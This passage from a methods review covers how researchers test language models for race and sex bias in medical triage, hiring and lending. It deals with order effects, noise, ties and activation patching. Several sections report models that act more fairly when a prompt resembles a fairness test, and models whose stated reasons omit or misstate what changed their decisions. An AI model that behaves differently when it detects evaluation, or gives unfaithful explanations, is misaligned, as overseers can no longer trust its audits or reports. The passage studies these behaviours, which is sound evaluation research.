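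Racial cues also change the text in ways unrelated to race. Translating a question into dialect alters its grammar and reading level. One model, OLMo2, never identified dialect speakers as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. The different advice would still matter to people who write in that dialect, but it is not evidence that the model responds to race. The standard English used for comparison is also not a specifically White dialect.

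An explicit label is the cleanest way to test whether a model responds to race as a category. But a hospital that wants to know how its own system treats patients should use the cues that appear in its records or patients' messages.

### Phrases that bring in other facts

Even an explicit label can mislead if the phrase around it gives the model a reason to choose. Here is a flawed case:

> Two patients with severe pneumonia need the last intensive-care bed. Patient A is a 34-year-old refugee and single mother. Patient B is a 36-year-old man who lives alone.

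If the model usually chooses Patient A, a researcher might report a preference for women or for refugees. But the descriptions differ in several other ways:

| Phrase | What it may bring in | Possible effect on priority |
|---|---|---|
| Single mother | Children with no other parent at home | Raises it, if dependents count |
| Refugee | Poverty, past hardship, interrupted medical care | Raises it as redress, or lowers it through a worse prognosis |
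| Lives alone | No dependents, and nobody to help after discharge | Lowers it for an intensive-care bed |

The last phrase could have the opposite effect in an emergency department. A nurse may reasonably worry more about a patient who lives alone, because nobody would notice if he got worse at home.

Hosseini and colleagues note that such details can also lead a model to choose between tied patients when it might otherwise have drawn lots.

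A repaired version for testing the effect of sex could read:

> Two patients with severe pneumonia need the last intensive-care bed. Patient A is a 60-year-old woman. Patient B is a 60-year-old man. Each has a 60% chance of survival with the bed and a 20% chance without it, and would live another 20 years after recovering. Both were born in this country, have average incomes, live with a partner and support no one else.

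Making both patients 60 years old rules out pregnancy without adding a sentence that would apply to only one of them. The researcher would then swap the words "woman" and "man" and present each version with the patients listed in both orders.

The effect of dependents needs a separate experiment, in which the woman, the man, both or neither have young children. The patients should be younger so that this is plausible. Suppose a model ignores sex but adds 0.5 to a patient's log-odds of getting the bed if they have children. A mother gets the bed over a childless man 62% of the time, and a father gets it over a childless woman equally often. When both or neither have children, each wins half the time. The flawed case includes only the first of these four comparisons, so the model's preference for parents looks like a preference for women.

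To separate the effect of a refugee's hardship from that of their nationality, a researcher could compare the refugee with someone from the same country who moved for a well-paid job.

Details about other people in the case can mislead in the same way. In Li and colleagues' experiment on assigning nurses, some tasks involved intimate care, such as replacing a urinary catheter. For these tasks, the models chose the female nurse in 105 of 108 answers when the patient was a woman, but in only 48 when the patient was a man. If every patient had been a woman, the models would have seemed to prefer female nurses almost always. Varying the patient's sex showed that much of this was a tendency to match nurse and patient, which some patients would want.

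A model may give an added fact too much weight, and the fact's position in the prompt may also affect the decision. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that information near the start and end of a prompt may carry different weight, so an added fact should appear in the same place in every version.

Leaving the case vague is usually worse. Gui and Toubia prove that no model can answer every question correctly if the prompts are ambiguous. A case in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) described a patient as injured without giving the cause or severity. This allowed two defensible readings, and the models split between them. If a group label shifts a model from one reading to the other, the choice changes because the model has inferred a different injury.

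### How order produces a preference from nothing

The patients' order can create a group difference even if the model ignores everything about them. If group X comes first in a fraction q of the pairs, and the first patient wins a fraction f of the choices, then

share won by X = q × f + (1 − q) × (1 − f)

In Gandhi and Balas's audit, the patient listed first won 76.6% of the choices. Suppose a model has the same tendency but no group preference, and the patient from group X is listed first 60% of the time. X would then win 55.3% of the choices (0.6 × 0.766 + 0.4 × 0.234 = 0.553). Across the audit's seven scenarios, the first patient's share ranged from 61.2% to 87.4%, which would put X's share between 52.2% and 57.5%.

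Collecting more answers does not help. In 1,000 choices, 55.3% is more than three standard errors from an even split, so a standard test would show a significant preference for X. With 10,000 choices, the false result would look even more convincing.

This kind of imbalance is easy to produce. Sorting patients alphabetically can put one ethnic group first more often, because surnames differ between groups. Random ordering is safer, but small experiments can still end up unbalanced. With 50 pairs, a given group will come first in at least 60% of them in about one experiment in ten. Presenting every pair in both orders removes the imbalance.

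Researchers also can't correct for option order with a figure from another study, because the effect can vary between models and even within one model. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, while GPT-4o had little or no preference for it. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found that the decision model Jev favoured the second statement in one set of questions and neither in another, although its developer reports a lean towards the first.

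The letter that labels an option can affect a model's choice independently of the option's position. *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that letters have the larger influence, though researchers disagree about the direction of the bias. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), a doctor listed last of five was chosen 6.2 percentage points less often than one with the same profile listed first. When the researchers varied the letters independently of the order, the option labelled E was still chosen less often. To separate the two effects when comparing a pair of patients, a researcher needs four versions of the question, so that each patient appears in both positions under both letters.

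### What both orders can and cannot fix

In the 12 favourable decisions in Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute, a policy think tank, the models chose the first candidate 57.2% of the time and women 56.4% of the time. The preference for the first candidate does not explain the preference for women, because Rozado kept the two files in the same order when swapping the gender field and the names, so women came first exactly as often as men.

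Using only one order would have either exaggerated the models' preference for women or hidden it. Combining the two figures suggests that the models would have chosen women about 63% of the time if the woman had always come first, and about 49% if she had always come second.

The design is less informative about order because each file stayed in the same position. If stronger candidates happened to come first more often, that would also raise the 57.2% figure. With 50 pairs in each of the 12 scenarios, chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

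When Rozado removed the explicit gender field, the models still chose women 54.1% of the time, presumably because the first names revealed the candidates' sex. Rozado drew the names at random from lists of 200 for each sex, so no single name could have produced this result.

Rozado recommends averaging several answers with the candidates in random order. This works when the position effect is moderate, but not when position determines nearly every choice. Suppose being first adds 5 to a patient's log-odds of being chosen and being a woman adds 1. The woman is chosen over a man 99.8% of the time when she comes first and 1.8% when she comes second, an average of 50.8%. Without the position effect, the same preference would lead to her being chosen 73% of the time.

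Li and colleagues' experiment is the extreme case, because outside intimate care the models always chose Candidate A. Each sex was therefore chosen 50% of the time on average, which would happen whether the models had no preference between the sexes or one too weak to override their preference for A. The researchers also tested whether the type of task affected the chosen nurse's sex. The odds ratio was 1.000, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.006 to 171, so the data were compatible with no effect or a very large one in either direction.

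The models nearly always gave the two nurses identical scores, which is better evidence of indifference than the even split. The prompt may also have encouraged the models to answer "A". Candidate A came first, the instructions told the models to evaluate A first, and the sample answer was "A". Li and colleagues did not vary these features separately, so they do not attribute the result to position alone. A better test would remove the sample answer, allow ties and report how often the same person wins in both orders.

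### How random variation can look like bias

Models often give different answers to the same question, which can also create an apparent difference between groups. Claude Haiku, one of the models Morla and colleagues tested, changed its score on about two-thirds of identical repeated requests.

The risk of finding a false difference grows with the number of groups. If a researcher scores the same file under six names, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will be larger than the gap between two scores, because there are more chances of an extreme score. For normally distributed noise, the gap is 2.25 times as large on average. If two identical runs typically differ by 4 points, the scores for six groups will typically span 9 points even when group has no effect.

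Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft. The spread across six groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs, and they took this as evidence of substantial bias. In the final version, they compared it with the spread expected from six repeated answers to the same text. The groups then differed by more than the noise in only 10 of 40 comparisons, down from 32, and most of those 10 came from a model whose answers varied too little to give a dependable estimate of noise.

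### Controls to build into a test

- Several cues: signal the group with an explicit label and with names, and add dialect if patients will write their own messages. Ask the model what it infers from each cue, and report the results separately.
- Placebo details: include changes that should not matter, such as a rare surname with no class association, and compare their effect with that of the group cue.
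- Balanced order: present every pair in both orders, and swap the letters too. For longer lists, put each person in every place equally often, as *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) did.
- Repeated runs: ask the model the same question again without changing anything. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) uses repeated scores of unaltered CVs as its baseline. Morla and colleagues treat two runs as the minimum and recommend three, with at least 36 different cases.

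## How a real group preference can stay hidden

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and report no difference between groups when a model does have a preference. This can happen in at least four ways:

- The model recognises the test. It may treat everyone equally because the prompt looks like a fairness test, then behave differently with ordinary patient records.
- The model can call a tie. If two descriptions are identical apart from a name, the model can rank them equally, even if it would favour one patient when forced to choose.
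- Opposite effects cancel. A model that favours women with chest pain and men with abdominal pain may show no overall effect of sex.
- The test is too small. If the margin of error is 10 percentage points, researchers will usually miss a preference worth 5.

### Charity appeals in three formats

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, using names to signal each claimant's race and sex. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, or divided $10,000 among them.

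The same models seemed to favour minorities when rating claimants but to penalise some of them when ranking claimants. They rated Black claimants 0.09 of a point higher than White claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants higher by smaller amounts. In the rankings, Asian claimants came an average of 0.067 of a position behind White claimants, and Black claimants did no better or worse than White claimants. These effects are small. If a White claimant overtook the Asian claimant directly ahead in one ranking out of thirty, the resulting gap would be 0.067.

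Lukk presented the appeals in two kinds of bundle. In a transparent bundle, the same appeal appears under several names, so the comparison is obvious. In a disguised bundle, each claimant also has a different story. Each race appears with each story equally often across the set, so a researcher can still separate the effects of race and story.

The median model always divided money equally among claimants in transparent bundles that varied race. In disguised bundles, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may recognise transparent bundles as tests, but also accepts that equal shares may be the right answer to identical appeals.

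The rise to $121 is weaker evidence than it looks because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction, so chance differences add to the average instead of cancelling out. These differences can be larger when the stories vary. Measuring how much chance contributes requires disguised bundles in which all the names come from one group.

### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

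Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran included such bundles in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), which tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field, they took 12 cases from Morla and colleagues' collection and presented each case under the 40 names Lukk used. The name was the only cue to race or sex.

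The models rated single cases from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision (in triage, whether to escalate the patient to urgent care), or ranked four cases with ties allowed. The rankings used four kinds of bundle:

| What differed within the bundle | Bundles tied | Bundles that models described as a fairness or bias test |
|---|---|---|
| Only the names, one per race | 100% | 89% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood, with names from one group | 100% | 89% |
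| Quality of the cases, with one name per race | 0% | 2% |
| Quality of the cases, with names from one group | 0% | 5% |

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female) in three fields and three formats. Without a correction, 36 tests would produce nearly two false positives on average. None of the comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Lukk's reversal did not appear in any field.

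The results do not rule out an effect of names. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 of a point higher than White applicants' in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, about half of Lukk's figure. Each difference would be statistically significant if tested alone. But even for lending, where the evidence is stronger, chance would produce at least one result that strong in 36 independent tests nearly one time in ten.

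The difference in triage ratings was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.015 to 0.021). This is good evidence against a gap of 0.05, roughly what Wang and colleagues found when they labelled patients as Black or White. However, it applies only to these 12 cases and to race signalled by name. The yes-or-no decisions are less informative because few or none of the 12 cases may be borderline.

The order of the cases may have mattered more than the names. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions in the disguised rankings, about twice the largest estimated effect of race or sex, but the margins of error are too wide to establish which effect is larger.

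Vohra and Ravikiran also found a false difference in their own results. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the job applications, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 of a point lower because the schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared ratings of the same applications, rewording changed the racial gap by only 0.01.

### What the ties and the recognition mean

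The models tied every bundle of cases that were identical except for one detail, whether that detail was race or a hobby, so the ties are not a special response to race. They also don't show that the models had no racial preference, because the instructions gave the models an easy way to treat such cases equally. The result is somewhat reassuring for a hospital that allows ties, but it is very weak evidence of how the models would choose if a hospital had to give its last bed to one of the patients.

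It is also hard to establish whether a model has recognised a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a fresh conversation and asked what the request was for. Given a list of possible purposes, the models picked "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised bundles that compared races. But they also picked it for 74% of the disguised bundles with names from a single group, which contained no racial comparison. When the models answered in their own words, they described only 2% and 5% of these bundles, respectively, as fairness tests, so the list had suggested the answer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *EvalDetectBench* that a prompt that measures recognition well in one model may do no better than chance in another.

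A model may recognise a test without changing its decision because of it. Every bundle that the models readily recognised as a test also contained identical cases, so either the recognition or the identical cases could explain the ties. Lukk cites Gao and Kreiss's finding that models gave more desirable answers in tests of gender bias when the prompt looked like an evaluation. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' stated awareness of being tested has little effect on their behaviour.

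### How small a preference the test could detect

Because the models tied all the identical cases, the evidence from rankings comes entirely from the disguised bundles. Vohra and Ravikiran checked how sensitive this part of the test was by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings and seeing whether their analysis recovered them:

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% confidence interval |
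|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected disparities of 0.25 and above but could not distinguish the smaller ones from zero. Lukk's ranking gap of 0.067 is in that smaller range.

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran equivalence tests to see whether they could rule out effects as large as Lukk's, which were 0.067 positions for rankings and 0.090 points for ratings. To pass, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie within those limits. In hiring, the first 150 disguised bundles ruled out only ranking gaps above 0.174 positions, which was too wide for the 0.067 limit. With 600 more, they could rule out gaps above 0.052 positions in either direction. However, this bound is for the gap between Black and White applicants, and the ranking penalty Lukk found was for Asian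 claimants.

They did not add bundles in triage, where the smallest ranking gap they had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.232 positions, more than three times Lukk's 0.067. A model would produce a gap of 0.232 if it moved a Black patient past the White patient directly ahead in one ranking out of nine. They would miss a gap of 0.067 nearly nine times in ten. Raising the chance of detecting it to 80% would take about twelve times as many triage bundles, because halving the error takes four times as much data.

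More data would not reveal a preference that a model uses only to break ties. The models could rank identical cases equally, and when cases differed in quality, they could order them by quality. The planted disparities don't help here, because they test the analysis, not whether the models had a chance to act on a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately left out forced rankings of identical cases, arguing that only position would systematically influence the answers.

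When they gave the five models Lukk's original appeals, ratings favoured Black claimants by 0.193 of a point and rankings put Asian claimants 0.064 positions behind. Both results were in the same direction as Lukk's, but neither was distinguishable from zero. Something about the charity appeals may produce the reversal, but this rerun is too imprecise to establish that.

### Why a forced choice found so much more

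Gandhi and Balas found that being Black multiplied a patient's odds of selection by about eight. Their experiment differed from Vohra and Ravikiran's in at least five ways:

| Feature | Gandhi and Balas | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Explicit race label | Name |
| Ties | Not allowed in the choice | Allowed in rankings |
| Model | One version of GPT-5 | Five other models |
| Equality | Stated, while social details varied | Identical text, or cases of different quality |
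| Task | Access to services such as specialist care or social work | Emergency escalation, hiring and lending |

Whether the model may declare a tie is probably the best single explanation, since a slight preference can decide a forced choice but have no effect when ties are allowed. Khan and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this directly. In it, GPT-4o stopped ranking countries once it could answer "No preference".

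But forcing a choice cannot be the whole explanation. Gandhi and Balas's model also gave each patient a priority score from 0 to 100. It could have scored patients equally, but it gave Black patients scores 12.9 points higher than White patients on average. The model gave its scores and its choice in the same answer, so it may have adjusted one to fit the other. Li and colleagues also found that a forced choice with explicit labels doesn't always produce a group effect, because their models kept choosing Candidate A.

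The cue for race is the next most plausible explanation. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 recognised Black users far less often from names than from explicit labels. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how well their models inferred race from names, so weak recognition could account for part of their result. Repeating Gandhi and Balas's comparisons on the same model, adding only an "equal priority" option, would show how much the ban on ties contributed.

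### When the model has to work out who someone is

Stating a person's race in a prompt makes it clear, but may also suggest to the model that it is being tested for fairness. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tried to give models the same information without that hint. They used 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options, and had people judge which option was better for a particular person in the story. Models first chose an option without knowing the person's identity, then chose again with the person identified as, for example, a Hispanic woman. Some prompts stated the identity directly, while others made the model deduce it from a logic puzzle with clues such as "Exactly 2 people are Asian".

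Across 13 models, the models switched to the worse option for a person 4.4 percentage points more often when they had to work out the person's identity from a puzzle than when a label stated it. They switched to the better option only 0.9 points more often. The models almost always solved the puzzles correctly, so misidentifying the person does not explain the shift. Shafiei and colleagues call this "performative compliance", meaning that a model acts fairly when a label makes the case resemble a fairness test and less fairly when the label is gone.

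But this is only weak evidence of a hidden preference between groups, because every group lost out on average, including men and White people. On the researchers' net measure, which subtracts harmful switches from helpful ones, women's lead over men fell from 2.3 points with labels to 1.8 with puzzles, while White people's lead over Black people grew from 0.9 to 1.3. The gap between White and Hispanic people widened most clearly, from 2.9 points to 5.0.

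Solving a puzzle may also affect a model's decisions whatever the puzzle is about. To check, the researchers gave six models equally hard puzzles about favourite numbers and letters, and signalled identity through names. In three small open models, these puzzles reproduced between 85% and 100% of the original shift, so the hidden label explains little of it. In Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, they reproduced only 33% and 19%, so the label may explain more of the shift. None of this involved choosing between patients, so the 4.4 points are not an estimate of harm in triage.

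### Even choices, uneven responses to pressure

A model can also choose two groups equally often but respond more strongly to a cue favouring one group than to the same kind of cue favouring the other. Blandfort and colleagues tested this by adding cues in favour of each group in turn. The two opposing cues had significantly unequal effects in 44.4% of the combinations of model, group comparison and cue type for which the model had shown no detectable preference without a cue, and in 43.0% after correction for multiple tests.

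In a small pilot, GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off, chose which of two queues of patients to treat first in an emergency-triage scenario after a mass-casualty incident. One queue had arrived by private ambulance from a residential community called Crestwood Hills, and the other had walked over from a nearby bus terminal. Without pressure, the model chose the ambulance patients 53% of the time and those on foot 47%.

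The researchers then added a statement that the chief of emergency medicine preferred one of the groups. Whichever group the chief favoured, the statement moved the model towards the patients on foot. The ambulance patients' share of the model's choices fell from 53% to 12% when the chief favoured them, while the share for patients on foot rose from 47% to 81% when the chief favoured them instead.

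The even split without pressure may have hidden a preference, but it could also have come from the number of patients in each queue, which varied from one to ten. A model that always treated the longer queue first would choose each group about half the time if the two groups had the longer queue equally often. Under pressure, the model may have treated the chief's preference for patients from Crestwood Hills as favouritism and chosen against it. The prompt gave no information about injuries, so there was little medical basis for either choice.

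Results from a second scenario make a consistent preference for poorer people less likely. When GPT-5.2 had to choose which area to evacuate first in a wildfire, it picked a public housing zone over a wealthier area 86% of the time without pressure. The cue this time was a survey supposedly showing that people preferred saving one of the two groups. The public housing zone's share fell to 52% when the survey favoured the wealthier area, but it also fell, to 67%, when the survey favoured the public housing zone.

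## What a model's stated reasons and internal workings add

A model's choices alone may not show why it favoured one patient. The model can also write out its reasons, and researchers with access to an open model can inspect the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Suppose a model gives a woman the last intensive-care bed and writes that she has the better prognosis. Prognosis is an accepted criterion, but the model might have written the same sentence after choosing her because she is a woman.

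### Swapping the groups and comparing the reasons

A reason-consistency test can catch this. The researcher swaps the two patients' sexes, leaves the clinical facts unchanged, and compares both the choice and the reason. The test works best when each patient has some advantage. Suppose Patient A has a 60% chance of survival and would live another 10 years, while Patient B has a 50% chance and would live another 12. The model first picks A, a woman, and cites her better chance of survival. After the swap, A is a man and B is a woman.

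| Choice after the swap | Stated reason | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A, now the man | Better chance of survival | Sex did not tip the choice, and survival may have |
| B, now the woman | More years to live | Sex tipped the choice, and the model changed its reason to fit |
| B, now the woman | Better chance of survival | Sex tipped the choice, and the stated reason is false |

The test is better at exposing a false reason than at confirming a true one. A model that always picks the first patient would choose A both times and could cite survival each time. So the researcher also has to change the fact the model cited, for example by lowering A's chance of survival to 40%. If the model still picks A, who is now worse off on both counts, survival did not decide the choice. As in other tests, each version needs several runs.

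Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to compare two applicants for a nursing job, then swapped the applicants' sexes. The model first preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man in 74% of 100 answers. After the swap, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. It often mentioned age and personal qualities but never sex. In one answer it favoured the younger woman for her problem-solving, and in another the older woman for her life experience.

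In the paired-choice model, those two percentages imply that being a woman multiplied a candidate's odds by about 2.6. The other differences between the candidates, including those in GPT-3.5's stated reasons, nearly cancelled out.

Matton and colleagues turned the idea into a general measure with three parts:

- The actual effect of a detail is how far the model's answers shift when the detail changes. They measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
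- The stated effect is the share of the model's explanations that give the detail as a reason.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between the actual and stated effects across all the details in a question.

On 30 medical exam questions, faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with wide margins of error. Demographic details had little effect on the two GPT models' answers, and their explanations rarely mentioned them. The explanations were less accurate about the influence of some clinical facts. In a case about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude's answer depended most on her mental state on arrival, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter of the effect. An inaccurate stated reason is therefore not, by itself, a sign of group preference.

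A model can also give a misleading reason for declining to choose. When Matton and colleagues asked which of two men, one rich and one low-income, was incompetent, both GPT models almost always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. Without the information on wealth, the models often chose the man who had asked for help. A triage model that declares a tie and explains that "both patients have the same prognosis" may likewise be reacting to the presence of group labels.

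These models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested three closed models on medical questions with misleading hints, and two of them almost never acknowledged the hints' influence.

### Details that change decisions but go unmentioned

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions:

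1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests details that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's sex or how formally they write.
2. It produces two versions of each application that differ in that detail.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. The researchers count the pairs in which the decision flips, and test whether significantly more flips go one way than the other.
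5. Another model reads the reasoning for the flipped pairs. If more than 30% of it cites the detail as a reason, the researchers drop the detail from their results.

They call what remains an "unverbalized bias". They tested seven models on job interviews, loans and university admissions, but not on medical tasks. The table counts the models with at least one such effect and gives the change in acceptance rates.

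| Task | Unmentioned effect of sex | Size | Unmentioned effect of race or ethnicity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job interviews | 5 of 7 models | 2.8–5.1 points | 5 of 7 models | 2.7–5.1 points |
| Loans | 5 of 7 models | 1.5–2.8 points | 2 of 7 models | 2.0–6.0 points |
| Admissions | 3 of 7 models | 2.6–6.0 points | 4 of 7 models | 2.6–5.8 points |

All of these effects favoured women or applicants associated with a racial or ethnic minority.

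A model can use the same fact to justify opposite decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 did this with two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

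When the researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B and told it to keep them out of its reasoning, the method detected 85% of the biases. But a model missing from the table may still respond to sex or race, because most gaps in the table are cases where the model mentioned the person's sex or race. Dismissing a detail counts as mentioning it. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model could write this, still be influenced by the background, and be left out of the results.

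Random variation creates the opposite error, because each model answered each version only once. Suppose 10% of pairs flip, 6% in favour of minority applicants and 4% against. If all the flips against are due to chance, and chance causes equally many in favour, it accounts for 8 of the 10 percentage points. A model that cited ethnicity every time it affected the decision, and only then, would cite it in 20% of flipped pairs, so the 30% rule would wrongly class its preference as unmentioned.

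Arcuschin and colleagues also point out that an unmentioned factor may be legitimate. In triage, a model might prioritize a patient because of a low oxygen level without mentioning it, and the method would flag oxygen level just as it would flag sex.

### Reasons given before and after a decision

The timing of an explanation also matters. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 self-driving-car dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine. The people in the dilemmas differed in age, sex, social status, fitness and number, and the models gave their reasons either before or after choosing whom to save.

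Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight concern outcomes, such as saving the most lives, or saving the person with the longest remaining life or the most dependents. The other eight concern duties and rules, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The balance in the table is the share of reasons about outcomes minus the share about duties and rules, so it runs from −1 to +1.

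| Measure | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons, all dilemmas | +0.05 | +0.23 |
| Balance, dilemmas about age | +0.36 | +0.58 |
| Balance, dilemmas about sex | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Chose the larger group | 79% | 64% |

When models decided before reasoning, they relied more on outcomes to justify their choices than when they reasoned first, yet they saved the larger group less often. Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide first choose by learned associations and then construct a justification. But the order also changed the decisions, so the two sets of reasons are partly for different choices. A better comparison of the reasons would use only the dilemmas in which a model made the same choice in both orders.

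Across models, the share of each type of reason also correlated more strongly with saving the larger group when models gave their reasons before choosing. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that reasons given first are more faithful, but acknowledge that they can't establish causality. A model can also give a sincere-sounding reason that doesn't support its choice. For example, if two people differ only in sex, "all lives are equal" supports drawing lots rather than saving the woman.

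A hospital might therefore ask a model for its reasons before its decision, but this can change the decision, as it did when reasoning brought the exchange rates between nationalities closer to 1. It also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning produces the answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues (*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, 2026) edited medical exam questions by reversing a symptom's severity, negating a finding or swapping the patient's age or sex. In the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these edits left both the answer and the reasoning unchanged, with no mention of the new detail.

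Keeping the same answer was usually right, since two clinicians found the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the edits they checked. The stronger evidence is that accuracy didn't change when the written reasoning was corrupted and the model continued from it. Most of these models were small, and models may depend more on written reasoning for problems they can't solve without it. They can probably choose between two briefly described patients without it.

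Differences in how a model words its reasons for different groups are even weaker evidence. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, told five models what the decision was, including in triage cases, and asked only for an explanation. The models made no decisions, so the results can't show what drives a choice. Veldanda also tested whether the size of the difference between two explanations exceeded zero, which is true of almost any two texts that aren't identical. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), 48 of 130 racial comparisons of hiring rationales for senior jobs were significant, but of those, 27 matched stereotypes and 21 went against them.

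### Changing the patient's sex inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for the activations that encode a patient's sex and race in OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

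One study used activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another while the model is running. When researchers asked for a description of a patient with multiple sclerosis, the model described a man only 6% of the time. They then replaced the activations for the name of the disease, in layer 18 alone, with those for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male". When they also doubled the inserted values, the model described a man every time. Race was more spread out across the model, with both early and middle layers affecting it, and changing several neighbouring layers worked better than changing one.

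The same technique changed clinical answers. The researchers took 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. For the sex comparison, they first removed the words that revealed the patient's sex. The model answered "yes" 3.5 percentage points more often with the female signal than with the male one, and 8.25 points more often with the Black signal than with the white one. When the text stated the patient's sex or race explicitly, the gaps were 3.6 and 4.3 points, respectively. In one diagnostic case for each comparison, patching also slightly changed the correct diagnosis's rank.

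Unlike a text swap, patching leaves the patient's record unchanged, so an unusual name or a difference in phrasing cannot explain the result, and no label in the record suggests a fairness test. Patching also shows that the internal signal alone can change the answer, but not that the model relies on that signal when it processes an ordinary record. To test that, researchers have to remove the signal and see whether the difference between groups disappears.

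Patching also doesn't show whether the model favors a group or infers something about the patient from group membership. Like a label in the text, the activations for "Black" may carry associations such as poverty or poor health. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women and in Black adults, so the model may have been applying a learned base rate. Doubling the activations also makes the size of the effect a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

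### Later work and larger models

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), two of the same researchers, combined internal evidence with stated reasons in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* They studied the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret. The feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use and incarceration.

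Strengthening this feature made the models call more patients at risk of becoming belligerent. The share rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' reasoning mentioned race. Because the researchers introduced the cause themselves, this is unusually direct evidence that a model's stated reasoning can omit what changed its answer.

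Ahsan and Wallace's intervention is weaker evidence about the role of race in ordinary decisions. They chose its strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers. The feature they strengthened also responded to gunshot wounds and altercations with the police, so strengthening it may have directly added a suggestion of violence.

Removing race features had little effect on more realistic tasks, such as deciding whether a patient needed pain medication. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the gap in four of five tests. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that, in complex cases, the models may spread race across many features and mix it with clinical concepts. If so, removing a few features is a poor test of whether race affects the models' decisions.

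Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found a similar spread in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models' internal representations of explicit racial labels and of indirect cues, such as needing an interpreter, overlapped only partly. This may help explain why tests with different cues lead to different conclusions. Hu and colleagues also stress that representing race is not a fault in itself, since a model needs the concept to understand a patient's record. Whether it is a fault depends on how the model uses the concept, but the study tested only the models' guesses about patients' race, not their treatment or triage decisions.

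The work on larger models concerns hiring. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared models before and after the training that adapts them to human preferences. Across 29 models, the versions with this training chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The effects were much smaller before the training.

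In Olmo-3-32B, the training had shifted the later layers towards hiring women and Black candidates, and slightly against hiring disabled candidates. In Qwen 2.5-72B, the shift was again least favourable to disabled candidates. These shifts show where in the model group labels begin to affect the decision, but not why they do. The trained models also gave women and Black candidates more credit for the same skills, an interaction between group and criterion. Wang, Shen and Thaler leave open whether this is rational inference or harmful bias.

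### Following the route through prognosis

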